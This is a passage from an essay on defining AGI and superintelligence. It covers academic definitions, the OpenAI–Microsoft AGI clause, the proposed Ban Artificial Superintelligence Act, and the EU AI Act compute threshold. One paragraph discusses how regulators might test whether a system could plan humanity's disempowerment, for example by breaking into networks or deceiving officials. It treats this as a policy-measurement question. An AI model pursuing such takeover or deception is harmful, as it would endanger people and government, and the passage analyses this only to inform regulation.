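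No finite system could do well in all computable environments, but a scale can be useful even if nothing can reach the top of it. The verdict on Legg and Hutter mistakes their scale for a goal. People can't use the scale because they can't measure where a system falls on it, so it fails the third demand. Legg and Hutter wrote that they would have to overcome practical challenges before they could base a test on it.

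Chollet says that human intelligence is "general" only in a limited sense, which Goldfeder and colleagues call a contradiction in terms. This is mainly a dispute about wording, because his measure would work just as well without the word "general".

The objection to OpenAI's definition is the most convincing. To find out whether a system outperforms people at most valuable work, someone would have to test it on an ever-growing list of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues think their proposal avoids this because they would measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks. But they also want the system to exceed humans at anything important, and the list of important things grows too.

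### One quantity or many

A ranking assumes that there is a single thing to rank. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls this assumption intelligence realism. Realists think intelligence is one capacity that dolphins, people and computers have to different degrees. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each suited to a particular body and surroundings, with no common scale. Legg and Hutter's formula is realist because it adds up rewards from different environments, which makes sense only if the rewards are comparable.

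Desert ants find their way home by keeping track of how far they have gone and in which direction. This works well in a featureless desert, but badly in a forest, where obstacles get in the way and landmarks are more useful. A realist would say that ants and people solve the same problem, planning a route under uncertainty, in different ways. A pluralist would reply that "planning a route" is a description human observers impose on the ant.

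Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism has a serious drawback. If every strategy that works in its own surroundings is intelligent, every species that has survived is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists instead ask about more specific properties, such as how dangerous one agent is to another.

We can compare systems without fully accepting either view. A person who can get home from both the desert and the forest has a wider range than an ant that can get home only from the desert. Similarly, GPT-6.2 scored higher than Inkling 2 Small on all three ARC-AGI tests, so it ranks higher however much weight each test gets. But GPT-5.6 beat Claude Opus 5 by about two points on ARC-AGI-2 and lost to it by about 22 on ARC-AGI-3. Ranking those two requires deciding how much each test matters, which a discovery about intelligence can't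 settle.

The choice between one quantity and many also affects policy. According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists tend to favour rules about how capable a system is in general, and pluralists favour separate rules for each use, such as medicine or policing. Rules about general capability need a definition of it that lawyers can apply.

### The AGI clause

Legal definitions have to work even when their readers have strong reasons to disagree. OpenAI and Microsoft wrote a definition of AGI into their partnership, which began in 2019. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. This gave OpenAI a reason to want AGI to arrive early and Microsoft a reason to want it to arrive late.

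TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the companies' 2019 contract, which became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman. The contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", almost exactly as OpenAI's 2018 charter did.

This definition replaces the everyday notion of intelligence with success at paid work. A system has to deal with the unforeseen only as far as paid work requires it. "Most" is also ambiguous. Suppose an economy has ten occupations, and a system outperforms people in six of them, which together pay 40 percent of all wages. The system outperforms people at most work if work is counted by occupation, but not if it is measured by wages. The value of work can also change. When machines can do a job cheaply, people stop paying much for it, and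 the work that remains valuable is whatever machines still do badly. A contract that uses this definition could then run into the problem Wang complained about, that AI is always whatever nobody has done yet.

The companies later agreed on a financial criterion, which was easier to measure. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by The Information about this 2023 agreement. Under its terms, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

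Profit is much easier to measure than intelligence, but it is a poor sign of intelligence. A company might earn $100 billion by showing advertisements next to a mediocre chatbot, while another might build a brilliant machine and earn nothing because its competitors gave theirs away. The test was also less exact than it looked because it concerned the ability to generate profits, which people could dispute long before anyone earned the money.

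In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). A panel can reach a decision without an exact definition, as a jury can decide whether a driver was careless. Independent review protects each company from the other's interpretation, though the result may depend on who is on the panel. The new terms also reduced the consequences of the decision, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI, although its exclusive rights would still end with AGI.

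The companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed, but two months later they amended the agreement again. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI will pay it a share of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from that phrase that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. If so, the companies have replaced the definition of AGI with dates and a payment cap, which can be applied without a theory of intelligence.

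On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares "AGI Era" With Astra Launch*. Under the earlier terms, an official declaration that it had reached AGI would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft's exclusive rights would have depended on the panel's verdict. Brockman's statement seems to have made no difference to the contract as it stood by September.

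### A ban on superintelligence

On the same day, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would make a definition of this kind part of criminal law. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid developing or deploying superintelligent AI, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for violators and a "corporate death penalty." Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the full text was not yet available. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026.

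Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. Either is enough:

- The system has, or someone could easily modify it to have, abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a broad range of domains or tasks.
- The system is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

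The first part is much broader than the usual meaning of "superintelligence". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book popularized the term, used it for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Under the bill, matching humans in a broad range of domains is enough. The philosophers and scientists who argued in *Nature* that language models already have human-level intelligence would presumably have to conclude that superintelligence already exists. The magazine Reason (November 2026) made a similar point with the headline *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*. It also reported that Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

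The sponsors have not always described the definition the same way. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* quotes a statement from Sanders's office about systems that "surpass human intelligence". A system that equals people without surpassing them would be legal under this wording and illegal under the summary's. The summary also doesn't specify which humans to use for comparison. A system that writes contracts better than most adults but worse than most lawyers might or might not count as matching human performance.

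The word "easily" raises a similar question. GPT-6 Astra did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when testers let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The change was easy to make, but nobody could be sure of its effect without trying it. Under the bill, a developer might have to know what a system could do after changes that nobody has thought of yet.

Courts have to decide borderline cases that people can leave open in everyday life. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. A definition that is good enough for a conversation about superintelligence may therefore be too vague to use in a criminal law.

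The second part of the bill's definition is based directly on the danger a system poses, rather than on a comparison with human intelligence. This is closer to what worries the sponsors, and it would cover a system that was bad at writing poetry and settling family disputes but could plan a successful coup. It is harder to test, since investigators can't let a system try to overthrow the government. They would have to test parts of the task, such as breaking into computer networks or deceiving officials, and judge whether a system that could do those parts could carry out the whole task. The answer would also depend on what the system had access to, since the same program might be harmless on an isolated computer and dangerous with a bank account and an internet connection.

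Laws often deal with such problems in two stages. A legislature forbids unsafe food, for example, and an agency decides how much lead makes food unsafe. The bill would create a federal agency to enforce the ban and monitor AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The agency could set more exact limits and revise them as systems changed, but it would still have to choose what to measure.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, without judging the model's intelligence. But if a better training method produces the same abilities with a tenth of the computation, two equally capable models can fall on opposite sides of the limit.
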